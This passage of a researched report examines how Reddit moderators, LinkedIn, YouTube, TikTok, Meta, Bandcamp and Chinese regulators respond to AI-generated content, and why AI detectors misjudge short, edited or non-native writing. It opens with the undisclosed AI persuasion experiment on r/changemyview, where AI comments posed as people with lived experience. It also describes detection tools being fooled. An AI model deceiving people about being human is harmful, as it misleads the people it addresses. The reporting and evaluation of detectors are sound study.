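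But some members would have objected to the comments even with a label. In their announcement, the moderators said that people don't come to r/changemyview to discuss their views with AI, an objection that applies even when the AI is disclosed. A member who changes their mind may also value that a stranger cared enough to argue with them. The deltas show that the arguments persuaded people who believed a person was making them, in some cases a person who had lived through what they described. They don't show whether members would have accepted labelled AI comments. Nobody repeated the experiment with labels, though it would have been easy to do with the members' consent.

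The subreddit's rule did not stop the researchers, because moderators can remove only what they notice. Reddit's systems had caught some of the accounts, but not enough to end the experiment. Once the moderators found out, they could do little except complain and tell people. Their private complaint led to a formal warning. The researchers gave up publication only after the complaint became public and Reddit threatened legal action.

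The strikers at Stack Overflow had more bargaining power than the moderators of r/changemyview, because the company needed their unpaid work every day, while the University of Zurich needed nothing from the subreddit once it had the data. Reddit's support made up for this. Reddit probably gave it readily, because an outsider had broken its terms as well as the subreddit's, and because its business depends on people believing that they are talking to other people. The Stack Overflow volunteers had no larger company to take their side, because their dispute was with their own host.

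## How LinkedIn, YouTube, TikTok and other commercial feeds respond to complaints

People who dislike the AI posts in their LinkedIn or TikTok feeds can complain, use the controls the company provides, or spend their time elsewhere. They can't go on strike as Stack Overflow's moderators did. The companies that receive these complaints often make their own AI tools.

LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, and has offered its members an AI writing assistant. The Next Web called this "building the firehose and the filter at the same time". Google, which owns YouTube, makes the video generator Veo. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched the image generator Muse Image in July 2026 and previewed a video generator. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that month that the two tools would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on Meta's services (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,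 *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*).

By contrast, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, Dan Roth, told CNN that low-quality AI posts all start to sound the same. CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) adds that users who see too many may leave for other platforms. A company can have both Zuckerberg's hope and Roth's worry, because AI tools increase the number of posts but not the time people have to read them. In Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, LinkedIn executive Laura Lorenzetti says that content creation on the site rose 14% in a year and links the timing to AI.

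### Labels, filters, reach, payment and reports

Companies have responded to complaints in five main ways. Some apply to AI-generated posts as such, while others apply to low-quality posts, whoever made them.

| Response | Who triggers it | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The poster, or the platform's detection | AI origin |
| "See less AI" setting (Pinterest, TikTok) | The viewer | AI origin |
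| Reduced reach | The platform | Low quality at LinkedIn, AI origin at Snapchat |
| Limit on payment | The platform | Repetition and copying at YouTube, deepfakes at X |
| Reporting button (LinkedIn) | The reader | The reader's impression |

Labeling is nominally the mildest response, but experiments have found that labels can sharply reduce engagement, which gives creators a reason to omit them. Platforms that look for AI content themselves also miss much of it. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested hundreds of AI-made images and videos in October 2025 and found that platforms frequently failed to label them. An audit of three generators and five social networks in March 2026 still found gaps. In August, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen companies, found them at six, and fooled all but one.

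These failures also weaken the "see less AI" settings, which hold back only the posts that the platform has recognised as AI-generated. A platform that judges quality instead doesn't need to know where a post came from. But it has to decide what counts as good, and viewers who object to all AI art will still see the polished kind.

Substack, which hosts newsletters, leaves readers to decide what to do about AI writing. In July 2026 it added a tool built with the detector company Pangram that lets readers scan a post for signs of AI writing, according to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026). This suits a site where people subscribe to particular writers and can cancel if they don't like the result.

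### LinkedIn promotes AI writing, then restricts it

LinkedIn began offering AI features to paying members in 2023, starting with summaries and job searches (Stuff). It later added an AI writing tool to the box where members compose posts. When a detector company estimated in 2024 that AI had probably written more than half of the site's long posts, LinkedIn's Adam Walkiewicz defended the tools, saying that AI could help members review a draft or beat the "blank page problem", and that their original thoughts were what mattered (InsideHook's *Does LinkedIn Have a Generative AI Problem?*).

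Some LinkedIn members objected to AI-written posts. In the summer of 2025, Kiara Stent, a marketer in Cape Town, read some 200 posts from about 50 profiles and concluded that AI had written three quarters of them. She told Bloomberg Law (*The Em Dash Wars*, 2026) that this "made me lose a little bit of respect", especially for senior people. Other members complained that LinkedIn's early measures against AI content had reduced engagement with their posts, according to Clark's *What's Happening With LinkedIn's Algorithm?* (2025).

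LinkedIn announced a much broader effort in May 2026. Its editors and content managers used written definitions to mark thousands of posts as generic or original, and usually more than one person judged each post. The company then trained software to recognise the same qualities. LinkedIn stops recommending posts that the software flags as generic but doesn't delete them, so few people beyond the author's own connections and followers see them. The effort also targets videos designed only to hold attention, such as construction accidents paired with bland safety advice, although a person may have filmed all of the footage.

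LinkedIn has consistently said that using AI is not in itself an offence. "It's OK to use AI to help you write", Lorenzetti wrote in a 20 May blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*. Comments are a partial exception, because LinkedIn's terms already prohibited tools that comment automatically on a member's behalf. Its software checks the speed and volume of comments as well as their wording. LinkedIn claimed its system was 94% accurate but did not publish how often it wrongly flags original posts.

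LinkedIn's position on AI slop was still awkward in May because the site offered a large "rewrite with AI" button (Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*). LinkedIn resolved part of the contradiction on 30 July, when its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, announced that it was replacing its "enhance your post" tool with one that proofreads without changing the writer's voice. Many Reddit moderators draw roughly the same line between polishing and writing. LinkedIn also introduced the "Seems like AI slop" button on 30 July.

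### How the button works

The button is in the menu at the corner of each post. Pressing it hides the post from that reader's feed, according to TweakTown's *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' report button for AI-generated posts*. Each report also helps train LinkedIn's software. Srinivasan said that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes", so the company wanted members' opinions on an ongoing basis.

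LinkedIn lets members report that a post "seems like AI slop." 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* remarks on the choice of a ruder phrase than one asking whether AI seemed to have written the post. The wording makes the reports harder to interpret, since a reader may press the button because a post sounds like a chatbot, because it is tedious, or because they dislike its author. But it fits LinkedIn's stated aim of finding posts that members consider worthless.

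A member whose post attracts enough reports may see a private message on the post's statistics page. Srinivasan said LinkedIn assumed good intentions and wanted to give helpful feedback. He also said that no single report determines a post's reach, and that safeguards stop members from using reports to target one another. The company has not publicly explained how the safeguards work.

TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* reports that over a million people pressed the button in its first two weeks, but CNN describes the same figure as a million clicks, which a small group of irritated members could have produced. Either way, LinkedIn has more than a billion members, so at most about one in a thousand had used it. The figure is good evidence that many people object strongly enough to open a menu and complain, but it doesn't measure what the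 average member thinks or whether the reported posts came from AI.

### Did LinkedIn's measures work?

In August Srinivasan said that views of what LinkedIn classifies as AI slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks. He credited both members' reports and changes to the detection software, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reports contributed. Because LinkedIn also decides what counts as slop, the figure is meaningful only if the definition stayed the same while the software changed.

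Outside measurements show much less change. GPTZero, which sells an AI detector, analysed posts that users of its browser extension had seen. Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that the AI share of LinkedIn posts rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, and was still about 40% in early December. If all those AI posts had been slop and members had seen 40% fewer of them, the share would have fallen to 30% or lower.

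Both results can still be right. LinkedIn doesn't count a thoughtful post as slop merely because AI wrote it, while GPTZero counts any post its detector flags. LinkedIn also leaves flagged posts visible to the author's connections, so a feed made up mainly of posts from connections would change little. GPTZero's figures, like Pangram's, come only from people who chose to install a detector. Shibu (2026) reports in *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* that LinkedIn disputes the detection companies' estimates altogether. The fairest reading is that LinkedIn may be showing people fewer of the worst AI posts, while AI writing in general remains about as common as before.

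GPTZero's wider figures are similarly ambiguous. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that GPTZero's detector flagged about 10% of posts on LinkedIn, X and Reddit in February, 19% across five platforms by July, and between 18% and 19% through October. He links the levelling-off to the platforms' new measures. But the July figure includes Facebook and YouTube, which the February figure doesn't, so part of the rise may come from adding those sites. The use of AI writing can also level off by itself once most people who want to use it are doing so. An earlier estimate for long LinkedIn posts levelled off after 2023, years before the crackdown.

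LinkedIn began targeting AI-generated comments in November. Its software now ranks suspected AI comments lower in the default "most relevant" view, though readers can still find them by changing the sort order. It also notifies authors only about comments it rates as worthwhile. Views of slop comments fell by more than 20% in testing, according to *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026).

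The effect on writers may be larger than the effect on readers. Roth describes a team of LinkedIn staff who act as "content therapists" for executives whose chatbot-polished posts have done badly. The staff ask the executives whether they enjoyed reading their own posts. James Noll, an engineer in Manchester, uses a detector and told Bloomberg he "definitely won't even open and read" the posts it flags. If many readers behave like him, people who post for professional attention have a reason to write their own posts regardless of LinkedIn's software.

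### Whether complaints caused the change

CNN and Hutchinson both present LinkedIn's measures as an answer to users' complaints. That is probably right, since the company asked members for reports and based its message to authors on how other members feel. Srinivasan also justified the change by saying that people come to LinkedIn to connect with real people, a point users had raised in their complaints. This evidence does not show which complaints mattered, or whether they would have been enough without a threat to the business.

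404 Media introduced the button as following its own reporting on AI posts at LinkedIn. Its coverage of the Pangram figures may have hurried the company, but it can explain the button's timing at most, because the figures came out in July and LinkedIn had already announced its change to recommendations in May.

LinkedIn had another commercial reason. Hutchinson points out that people increasingly find information through chatbots, which tend to cite sites where users check each other's contributions. A site full of generic text could lose traffic from chatbots as well as its human readers.

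### YouTube, TikTok, Pinterest and Snapchat

YouTube has focused on which channels can earn from advertising. In July 2025 it renamed its ban on "repetitious" material a ban on "inauthentic" material, which covers videos that a channel mass-produces or repeats from a template. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the result as a limit on earnings from AI-made copies of other creators' work. YouTube called the revision a clarification because mass-produced and repetitive videos had been ineligible for payment for years. The revision therefore gives little evidence that complaints about AI changed the company's policy.

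The payment rule targets the motive behind much of this material. MIDiA Research's *Seems like AI slop* (2026) argues that far more people use AI to make content for views and payments than to assist their own creative work. Removing the payment should discourage them, but not people who post to sell something or build an audience. The rule also still allows creators to use AI heavily in original videos.

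In his January 2026 letter, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company was building on its systems against spam and clickbait to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content. He also promoted YouTube's own AI creation tools, which he said more than a million channels used daily in December. YouTube has also asked viewers to rate whether videos feel like AI slop, which resembles LinkedIn's button except that YouTube prompts viewers for the feedback.

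In November 2025, TikTok added AI-generated content to the list of topics, such as dance and food, that people can ask to see more or less of. The setting changes how much AI content people see but doesn't remove it. This treats AI content as a matter of taste, which suits people who like some AI videos but are tired of them. It helps less with viewers' concerns about being deceived. TikTok's labels address those concerns, and in 2026 the company expanded them and its lessons for users on recognising AI material. By August, according to a TechRadar headline, TikTok was also complaining that AI spam "crowds out original creators".

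Pinterest's users look for things to make, wear or buy, so a picture of an impossible kitchen wastes their time even if it is beautiful. In October 2025 the company, which had already begun labelling AI images, let users reduce them in categories where they are common, including beauty, art, fashion and home decoration. Pinterest presented the setting as a way to personalise the feed. It was probably a response to complaints, since users had been objecting to AI pictures for some time, but this is inferred from the timing.

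Snapchat has gone further than these companies in restricting videos because they are AI-generated. On 31 July 2026, a day after LinkedIn's announcement, it said it would stop recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, the part of the app that shows videos from strangers. It cited the spread of repetitive AI content across the internet, but the change applies regardless of a video's quality.

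Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the restriction doesn't apply to videos that users edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools, which will carry a notice instead. This exemption may follow from a rule about fully generated videos, because an edited video still has a human original. But Snapchat exempted only its own tools, and it benefits when people keep using them.

### Meta's narrower concessions

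Meta has given way on particular features while promoting AI content overall. In 2024 it began putting a "Made with AI" label on images whose metadata indicated the use of an AI tool. Photographers protested that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. That July, Meta changed it to "AI info". This is one of the clearer cases of a company changing course after complaints, because Meta acknowledged that the labels had not always matched people's expectations. However, the photographers wanted fewer labels, and the change did nothing for people who wanted to see less AI content.

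In July 2026, Instagram made a second retreat by removing a feature that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles. Hutchinson lists this removal among the platforms' restrictions on AI content, along with a new option for users to stop others from remixing their posts with AI. Wide public support for protection against unauthorised AI copies probably helps explain why Meta dropped the feature. Both changes protect people's likeness and work from Meta's tools, but they don't reduce the number of AI pictures in users' feeds.

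Meta appears to expect people to enjoy AI content once it is good enough. Zuckerberg told investors that the Muse models would make its services "a lot more useful and engaging". Evidence from X and TikTok suggests that many viewers like such content.

### Sites where artists are the customers

Artists and musicians have had more success with complaints on sites that depend on their work. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, launched an AI image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. It also let artists mark their work as off limits to companies collecting material for AI training, but only if they applied. After an outcry, DeviantArt almost immediately made every work off limits by default unless the artist chose otherwise.

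DeviantArt changed the default so quickly that it is hard to doubt the complaints were the cause. But the change was a small concession for the company, which kept the generator even though the artists had objected to more than the default.

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, went much further in January 2026. It prohibited music generated "wholly or in substantial part by AI", asked users to report suspected cases, and reserved the right to remove music on suspicion alone. The company wanted fans to be confident that humans had made what they were buying. The ban applies regardless of the music's quality, so it addresses objections to AI origin. Bandcamp presented it as a commitment to its musicians, so we can again only infer how far complaints prompted it.

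Spotify, a streaming service, has acted mainly against mass uploading. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) mentions that Spotify removed 75 million tracks, many of them bulk or duplicate uploads. Spotify divides a pool of money among rights holders according to listening, so an uploader who attracts plays to thousands of cheaply made tracks takes income from other musicians. Removing the tracks lets Spotify protect those musicians without deciding whether AI music is acceptable.

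### China's mandatory labels

Chinese law requires AI-generated content to be labelled. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

The rules place duties on everyone who handles the material. A company whose AI tool makes the content must add a label that people can see or hear where the rules require one, and must also put a hidden label in the file's data. A person who posts the content must declare it. The platform then checks the file and chooses among three notices:

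- If the hidden data shows that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers so.
- If there is no hidden label but the user declares AI use, it tells them the content may be AI-generated.
- If neither is present but the platform finds other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

The second and third notices are unusual because they show viewers how strong the evidence is. Most Western platforms use the same label whether the poster admitted using AI or software flagged the post as probably AI-generated. Chinese viewers can, at least in principle, tell when AI use is only suspected.

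The Measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels. A toolmaker may provide a file without a visible label if a user asks for one, but it must then keep a record for at least six months. The user must still declare the content when posting it.

All of this depends on whether AI made the content. A careful AI illustration and a nonsensical AI video get the same notice, and the Measures don't require a platform to show either one less. The labels also aren't evidence of what Chinese users want, because platforms had to add them whether or not anyone had complained. A company's voluntary decision to hide AI posts is some evidence of what its users want, or of what it believes they want.

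### Why companies chose different responses

The differences between the companies follow their businesses fairly closely.

| Platform | What people mainly come for | How AI volume affects creators | Whether the company gains from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Professional contacts and advice | They lose attention that may bring work | Little, if readers leave |
| YouTube | Entertainment and instruction | They lose views and advertising income | Yes, when people watch |
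| TikTok | Entertainment | They lose views and some income | Yes, when people watch |
| Pinterest | Ideas to make or buy | They lose visits and sales | Little, if the ideas are useless |
| Facebook and Instagram | Friends and entertainment | They lose attention and some income | Yes, and Meta makes the tools |
| Bandcamp | Music by particular artists | They lose sales | Little, if fans stop trusting it |

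Companies have more to lose from AI content when people come to their platforms for a particular person, and they tend to restrict it more. Bandcamp's business depends on the connection between fans and musicians, so it loses few customers by banning AI content. Entertainment feeds gain from any video that people watch to the end, so YouTube, TikTok and Meta mostly label AI content, let viewers ask for less of it or stop paying for the worst of it.

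Snapchat's Spotlight is an entertainment feed, yet the company stopped recommending fully generated videos there. It may have decided that authenticity would distinguish it from larger rivals. Hutchinson thinks the companies have overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI and that a social platform will inevitably ban it outright. That platform may be a small or new one with little to lose.

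## Detection errors and false accusations

Before Snapchat can stop recommending an AI video, or a volunteer moderator can delete an AI comment, someone has to decide that AI made it. Posters seldom admit using AI, and the text or picture rarely contains proof. Moderators and platforms therefore rely on signs of AI use, but work made without AI sometimes shows the same signs.

### What moderators look for

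Lloyd and colleagues asked their fifteen moderators how they recognise AI content. They did not publish the exact signs, because posters could learn to avoid them, but they sorted the answers into four groups. A person working without AI could show any of these signs.

| Sign | Moderators who mentioned it | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or appearance | 12 | Text that keeps repeating one point, or pictures that look like an average of other pictures | A padded or conventional style |
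| Account details and behaviour | 6 | A post written very differently from the same user's replies | People take more care over posts than replies |
| Departure from the subreddit's style | 4 | An unusually formal answer on r/AskHistorians | A new member who doesn't know the customs |
| False information | 4 | A 16th-century French painter nobody has heard of, on r/museum | A mistake |

Most of the moderators also used software. Some set Automoderator to look for suspicious phrases, and six pasted posts into AI detectors. The r/WritingPrompts team built a bot to run detectors on every new post but never deployed it. One of its moderators had seen a detector flag every poem as AI, which the moderator attributed to the poems being short.

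Most of the moderators were confident in their methods, but Lloyd and colleagues were concerned that they seemed unaware of possible bias. Moderators get little feedback that would reveal their mistakes. When one wrongly deletes a human post, it looks to the team like another AI post caught, and the author's denial looks like what a guilty poster would write. The r/news moderator who thought "there has to be a lot that we're missing" was worried about the opposite error, failing to detect AI posts.

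### How well a group can tell

Members of r/RealOrAI are an unusual source of evidence because they sometimes learn the right answer. A member who knows whether a picture, video or recording is real can post it as a challenge and send the answer privately to the subreddit's bot. After 12 hours, the bot summarises what commenters think and reveals the answer. Elmas found 285 challenges with both a summary and an answer, so he could compare them.

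| | Group said AI | Group said real |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made (119) | 95 | 24 |
| Real (166) | 55 | 111 |

The group classified 72% of the items correctly, better than the 58% it would have scored by calling everything real. But it mistook a third of the real items for AI and missed a fifth of the AI ones.

As members grew more suspicious over the year, their odds of misjudging a real item rose by about 16% a month. They also became better at catching AI items, so overall accuracy barely changed.

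Elmas also studied 10,745 comments that gave reasons. About 70% pointed to something visible or audible, such as odd hands or lighting, and only 4% traced the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search. Commenters who claimed expertise in what the picture showed, such as a nurse discussing medical equipment, argued more often that it was real. Unusual but genuine details may look wrong to people who don't know the subject.

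Small groups of commenters are less reliable than larger ones at judging whether an item is AI-generated. On the 20 challenges where exactly three commenters gave a clear verdict with reasons, the majority was right only 45% of the time, and in nine of its eleven errors it called a real item AI. With four or more such commenters, the majority was right 85% of the time, though this covers only 27 challenges. Moderators should be cautious when they receive only two or three reports that a picture "looks AI."

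These figures may not apply to an ordinary subreddit. Members choose challenges that are hard to judge, and the rules discourage them from posting the source, which would often show whether the content was AI-generated. Only 37% of submitters supplied an answer. The evidence covers only images, video and sound, so it can't show how well a group would judge text.

### Detectors and short posts

Most AI text detectors work in one of two ways. Some use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, since AI models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others are trained on thousands of examples of human and AI writing. Both kinds give each text a score, and whoever sets up the detector chooses the threshold above which a text is labeled AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing.

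Short posts are hard to classify because many detectors average a score over all the words, and an average over ten words varies more than one over two hundred. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three freely available detectors on Wikipedia articles, news stories, Amazon reviews and text from two small AI models. They measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words.

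The best of the three detectors was Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models. Janga and Zhan first set its threshold to flag 5% of 200-token human passages and used the same threshold on shorter passages. They then reset the threshold at each length so that it still flagged about 5% of human passages, and measured how much AI text Binoculars detected.

| Length in tokens | Human passages flagged, using the 200-token threshold | AI passages caught, after resetting the threshold |
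|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 11% |
| 50 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% |
| 200 | 7% | 59% |

A moderator who checks one-line comments with a detector designed for essays may flag more than a quarter of the people who wrote their comments themselves. Resetting the threshold protects these people, but the detector then misses most AI comments. The simplest of the three detectors made the opposite error. It scored short human passages as less predictable than long ones, so it flagged only 1% of 10-token human passages. Even when Janga and Zhan allowed it to flag 5% of them, it caught under 4% of the AI passages.

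Some researchers recommend that detectors answer "not enough text" when they can't catch a useful share of AI writing at a given length. If a detector had to catch 80% of AI writing, none of the three in their test would give a verdict on any passage. Comments written without AI help in the discussion experiment by Møller and colleagues averaged 19 words, or about 25 tokens, so a strict detector would have refused to judge nearly all of them.

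Detectors can also learn from their training data to associate short text with AI. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained two detectors on Kazakh writing. At its usual threshold, one of them flagged 8% of full-length human passages as AI-written but 24% of those cut to their first 50 words, partly because the AI texts in the training data were shorter than the human ones. Chatbots can also misjudge short text. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), a language model rated students' one-sentence answers as more likely to be AI-written than answers AI had written, although it did better on longer work and on computer code.

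Detectors also miss a lot of AI writing on social media. Three multilingual detectors caught about three quarters of the AI-written posts in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026). *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used the detector Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments, but GPT-4o was the only model whose comments the detector could reliably recognise.

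Commercial detectors do much better on longer English text that nobody has edited with AI. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample from a collection that includes Reddit posts, news and research abstracts. They also identified every AI text, including some from recent models. These results are a strong reason not to dismiss all detectors because of the early ones. But no errors in 200 human texts is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%, and the sample gives little evidence about one-line comments.

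A detector's error rate can also change with the kind of writing. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, found that trained detectors did much worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), detectors set to flag 1% of human text in a standard collection flagged more than 1% of human text on real web pages. The errors clustered on particular sites, apparently because the page templates triggered the detectors.

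### Text that AI has edited

Detectors are least useful when a person wrote a text and AI improved it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. After the researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38%.

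The detectors correctly detected that AI had changed the wording, and Gemini's instructions allowed it to rewrite sentences, not just correct grammar. But the score doesn't show whose ideas the abstract contains, so it can't distinguish a researcher who wanted smoother English from someone who had a chatbot write the whole abstract. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes the same problem in Arabic.

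Whether flagging AI-edited text is a mistake depends on the community's rule. Hacker News bans AI-edited comments, so flagging one there would be correct. On r/changemyview, a moderator was willing to accept a post that ChatGPT had polished, so removing it would be an error even if a detector had correctly identified ChatGPT's edits. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) makes this point about detectors in general, and finds that even Pangram, which its makers trained to avoid false positives, had a high rate of them under some definitions of AI text.

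Some detectors have a "mixed" verdict for partly AI-written text, which can lead to false accusations if moderators treat it as proof. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), researchers ran GPTZero and Pangram on college application essays written before ChatGPT. Very few received an "AI" verdict. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less certain results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's also rose sharply when they counted "mixed" verdicts.

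Detection of translated text is less well tested. Karr and colleagues did not include it, and Ozaman put machine-translated passages in a grey category with human writing that AI had polished. That category fits the German historian on r/AskHistorians, who did the research but used a chatbot to put the answer into English. A moderator needs to know how the historian worked, and a detector score cannot show that.

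### Why rare AI posts make mistakes common

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about many of the posts it flags if AI posts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subreddit receives 1,000 posts, 50 of them AI-generated. A detector that catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 45 AI posts and 19 of the 950 human posts. If moderators removed everything it flagged, 19 of the 64 removals, or about 30%, would be mistakes.

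Now suppose AI made only 10 of the 1,000 posts. The same detector catches 9 of them and flags about 20 of the 990 human posts, so about 69% of the removals are mistakes. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but there are fewer AI posts to catch and about as many human posts to flag by mistake.

In data from Pangram's browser extension, AI had written about 12% of the Reddit posts that start a thread but only about 2% of replies. With the hypothetical detector, around one in seven flagged posts would have been written by humans, compared with more than half of flagged replies. Replies are also shorter, so a real detector would probably make more errors on them.

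The next table uses measured error rates instead of invented ones and assumes that 5% of posts are AI-made, close to the overall share on Reddit.

| Who or what judged | AI items caught | Human items wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/RealOrAI members, mainly images and video | 80% | 33% | 89% |
| Binoculars, 50 tokens, threshold reset | 22% | 5% | 81% |
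| Binoculars, 200 tokens, threshold reset | 59% | 5% | 62% |
| Fakespot, a public detector, on Kazakh text | about 36% | 26% | 93% |
| Ozaman's own detector, on Kazakh text | 85% | 1% | 17% |

Ozaman calculated the Fakespot figure himself, and the others use the same arithmetic. The r/RealOrAI row probably makes detection look worse than it is for ordinary posts, because the challenges are hard. Ozaman's detector may do worse in use than in the test, because he chose its settings after seeing some of the test results. He also found that many of the human passages were truncated or otherwise defective, but Fakespot flagged a similar share of the sound ones.

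If Pangram's error rate is as low as the company claims, only about one in 500 of its flags would be a mistake. If the rate is 1.5%, the highest that the test on 200 human texts leaves plausible, about one in five would be. Moderators can check which rate is closer to the truth by running the detector on their subreddit's posts from before ChatGPT, as Stack Exchange staff did with the detectors of 2023.

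### Who gets accused

Detectors more often falsely flag people whose style resembles a chatbot's. The best-known evidence is from 2023, when researchers tested seven detectors on English essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors called more than half of these essays AI-generated but made almost no errors on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The researchers suspected that a limited vocabulary made the TOEFL essays predictable. When they had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged them less often.

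Later tests are more mixed. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested thirteen free detectors, at their standard settings, on manuscripts by non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2022, before AI could have written many of them. The detectors flagged from 0% to 100% of the manuscripts. Binoculars flagged almost none, while a detector based simply on word predictability flagged all of them.

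Native speakers at an editing company had then corrected each manuscript by hand. The corrections lowered one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%, so writing more like a native speaker doesn't reliably prevent false positives. The study can't show whether the detectors treat non-native writers worse than others, since it included no manuscripts originally written by native speakers.

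*Different Time, Different Language* (2026), a Czech study, found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were, on average, less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. Ozaman describes the study as finding no systematic bias. The 2023 result therefore doesn't hold for all detectors, but it isn't obsolete. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, a range that includes most forum comments.

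Non-native writers also have more reason to use AI for translation or correction, so even an unbiased detector is more likely to flag their writing. The rules of r/opensource forbid AI translation, so a programmer with poor English has to write without that help, and the result may still look suspicious.

A formal or technical style can attract suspicion too. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Texts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to score higher. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, though, and nobody knows which of the recent abstracts involved it. The evidence is clearer in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), where human-written medical texts dense in specialist terms got scores similar to those of AI writing. The researchers advise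 against removing content based on such scores alone. Autistic people may also be at higher risk, although *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* calls the earlier evidence for this anecdotal.

If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written posts and its errors fall at random, someone who posts 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag. In practice the errors probably fall repeatedly on the same few people, because a person's style doesn't change much from one post to the next. Those people may be under constant suspicion, while most members never have a problem and see no reason to complain.

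### A banned painter

Artists face similar accusations, including in hostile comments on art subreddits. Around the end of 2022, Ben Moran, an artist in Vietnam, posted a digital painting called *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, which had nearly 22 million members according to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*. Moderators removed the painting under a rule against "memes, AI, filters, or other low quality work" and banned Moran permanently, according to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*.

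Moran asked for an explanation and offered to send the layered Photoshop files to show how the picture was made. A moderator answered, "I don't believe you", added that the picture was "so obviously an AI-prompted design that it doesn't matter" whether Moran had painted it, and told Moran to find a different style. Moran then posted evidence of the work on Twitter and told Artnet News that the replies had been hurtful.

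The moderator had stopped asking whether AI made the picture and was punishing Moran because it looked AI-generated. Evidence of how Moran worked could not have changed that judgement, because it was about style.

Accused writers can suffer even after they are cleared. In 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation investigated claims that AI had written some of the winning entries in its short story prize. It spent a month reviewing the winners' drafts and outlines, and cleared them. Its publishing partner, the magazine *Granta*, left anyway, citing editorial integrity (McLennan 2026, in *AJ Chronicles*). McLennan objects that demanding proof favours artists who keep careful records of their process over those who work without notes. A forum also could not spend a month investigating each disputed comment.

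Accusations can also harm people who are never banned. Benn Jordan, a musician who makes videos, hired a comic book illustrator for one of them, and commenters called the drawings AI. *Not Everything is AI Art* identifies the illustrator only as Steve, because linking him to the accusation might harm his reputation. As a result, Steve did not get full credit for drawings he made by hand. Commenters were sometimes right about Jordan's videos, though. He admits that he used a couple of licensed images without noticing they were AI-made.

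### When the moderators' safeguards work

To reduce the risk of false accusations, moderators are careful about accusing anyone and weigh several signs together. Some judge a post's quality or the poster's conduct without deciding whether AI wrote it.

Careful moderators usually wait or ask the suspected user before acting. An r/explainlikeimfive moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that the team might watch a suspect "for a bit of time" to avoid banning someone who hadn't used ChatGPT. Watching gives moderators more text to judge, which partly solves the problem of short posts. It works best when a mistake does little harm, such as leaving a dull answer up for a week, and worst during a spam attack. Asking helps if the person can explain their argument or show drafts, and if moderators are willing to change their minds. Moran could do this, but the r/Art moderators were not willing to reconsider.

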